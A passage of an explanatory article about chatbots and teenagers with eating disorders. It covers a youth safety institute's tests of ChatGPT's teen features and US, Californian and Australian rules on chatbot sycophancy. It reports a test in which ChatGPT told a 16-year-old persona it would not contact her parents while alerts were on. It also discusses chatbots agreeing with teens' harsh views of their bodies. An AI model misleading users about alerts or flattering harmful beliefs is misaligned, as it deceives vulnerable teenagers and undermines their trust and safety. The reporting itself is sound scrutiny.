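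| Replies to prompts that called for a crisis resource | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |
| Eating disorders only: offered any resource | 78% | 83% |
| Eating disorders only: named a crisis hotline | 0% | 0% |

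The content of ChatGPT's replies about eating disorders was mostly good. In a sequence on a 13-year-old's account, it refused to support restriction or help her hide symptoms from her mother. It also recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician. The institute's clinical reviewers judged that much of the content of ChatGPT's crisis replies was sound.

The drop in questions is more worrying for body-image disclosures. Before the launch, ChatGPT often asked whether the teenager felt faint or had chest pain, and her answer could change how urgent the situation appeared. Without those questions, the reply can draw only on what she chose to mention. The replies also became about half as long, but their reading level on matched prompts rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. A frightened 13-year-old might not understand a phrase like "compensatory running".

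The launch may not have caused all of these changes. The institute tested the two versions one after the other, and OpenAI could have changed the underlying model in between.

Parental alerts were unreliable. Testers posing as teenagers in crisis spent up to an hour on each of more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. The institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. That would explain some of the failures, but testers had linked some accounts for longer. In the institute's longer tests, the parent account received one alert about disordered eating. With so few alerts, it's hard to tell what triggers them.

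A reliable alert could bring in an adult who can see whether the teenager eats, but it might also stop her from confiding. ChatGPT made this problem worse in one test by telling a 16-year-old persona that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were on. A girl who later learned that it had sent an alert would have reason to distrust both the chatbot and the adults it told.

Teenagers with adult accounts may get none of these protections. Over seven days, testers sent ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. In the prompts, they described middle school and even gave their age as 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to the teen version.

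The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that its safety features work. The institute receives funding from philanthropy and from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence. Its rating covers far more than eating disorders, and its published figures count referrals, questions and alerts, so they don't show how often ChatGPT agreed with teenagers' harsh remarks about their bodies. OpenAI has begun publishing its own under-18 evaluations, which include eating disorders. It describes them as tests of "challenging sensitive-content cases", which may not include cases where ChatGPT simply agrees with a teenager who says "I'm too big".

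### Age limits and laws

Lawmakers have focused on crises and explicit material. *AI Chatbots*, a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Several states had based their proposals on California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots. In Australia, industry codes registered by the eSafety Commissioner have applied to AI companion chatbots since March 2026.

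| Safeguard | What it covers | Would it stop "It does sound like you're bigger than the others"? |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's limit on under-18s | All open-ended chats | Yes, if the company knows the user's age |
| California's SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm content, sexual content for minors, reminders that the chatbot isn't human | No |
| Australia's industry codes | Children's access to harmful material, including material that encourages disordered eating | Probably not |
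| A default proposed in Virginia | Sycophancy itself | Perhaps, but it isn't law |

Character.AI's limit is the only one of these safeguards that would clearly stop a character from telling a teenager she is too big. It does so by blocking everything a character could say to her, including advice to tell her mother. The limit also depends on age checks, and she can switch to a general-purpose chatbot in seconds.

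SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Its duties don't mention eating disorders. An operator could treat severe restriction as self-harm, but one that wanted to do the minimum could decide not to. The break reminders might interrupt co-rumination, but only after three hours. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after lawmakers added exemptions at the industry's request, including for smart speakers and video games.

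The Australian codes mention disordered eating, so they should cover a chatbot character that coaches someone to starve. They target material that encourages harmful behaviour or gives instructions for it. Agreeing with a teenager's plan to skip lunch might count, but agreeing that she looks disgusting probably wouldn't.

Congress was considering several bills when the Virginia report appeared in August 2026. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would require crisis referrals and break reminders, and order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, which could supply some of the missing evidence. The bill would also block states from passing laws on the same matters, which might prevent them from addressing chatbots' agreement with users.

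The Virginia report's policy options come closest to addressing the problem. One option is for companies to provide a default model with "limited sycophancy" and require users to create an account before switching to another version. Lawmakers would still have to define sycophancy in a way that distinguishes agreeing with a belief from acknowledging a feeling. Another option is a default model without "emulated empathy". A strict reading of that could stop a chatbot from telling a teenager that her day must have been exhausting, so that it corrects her without comforting her.
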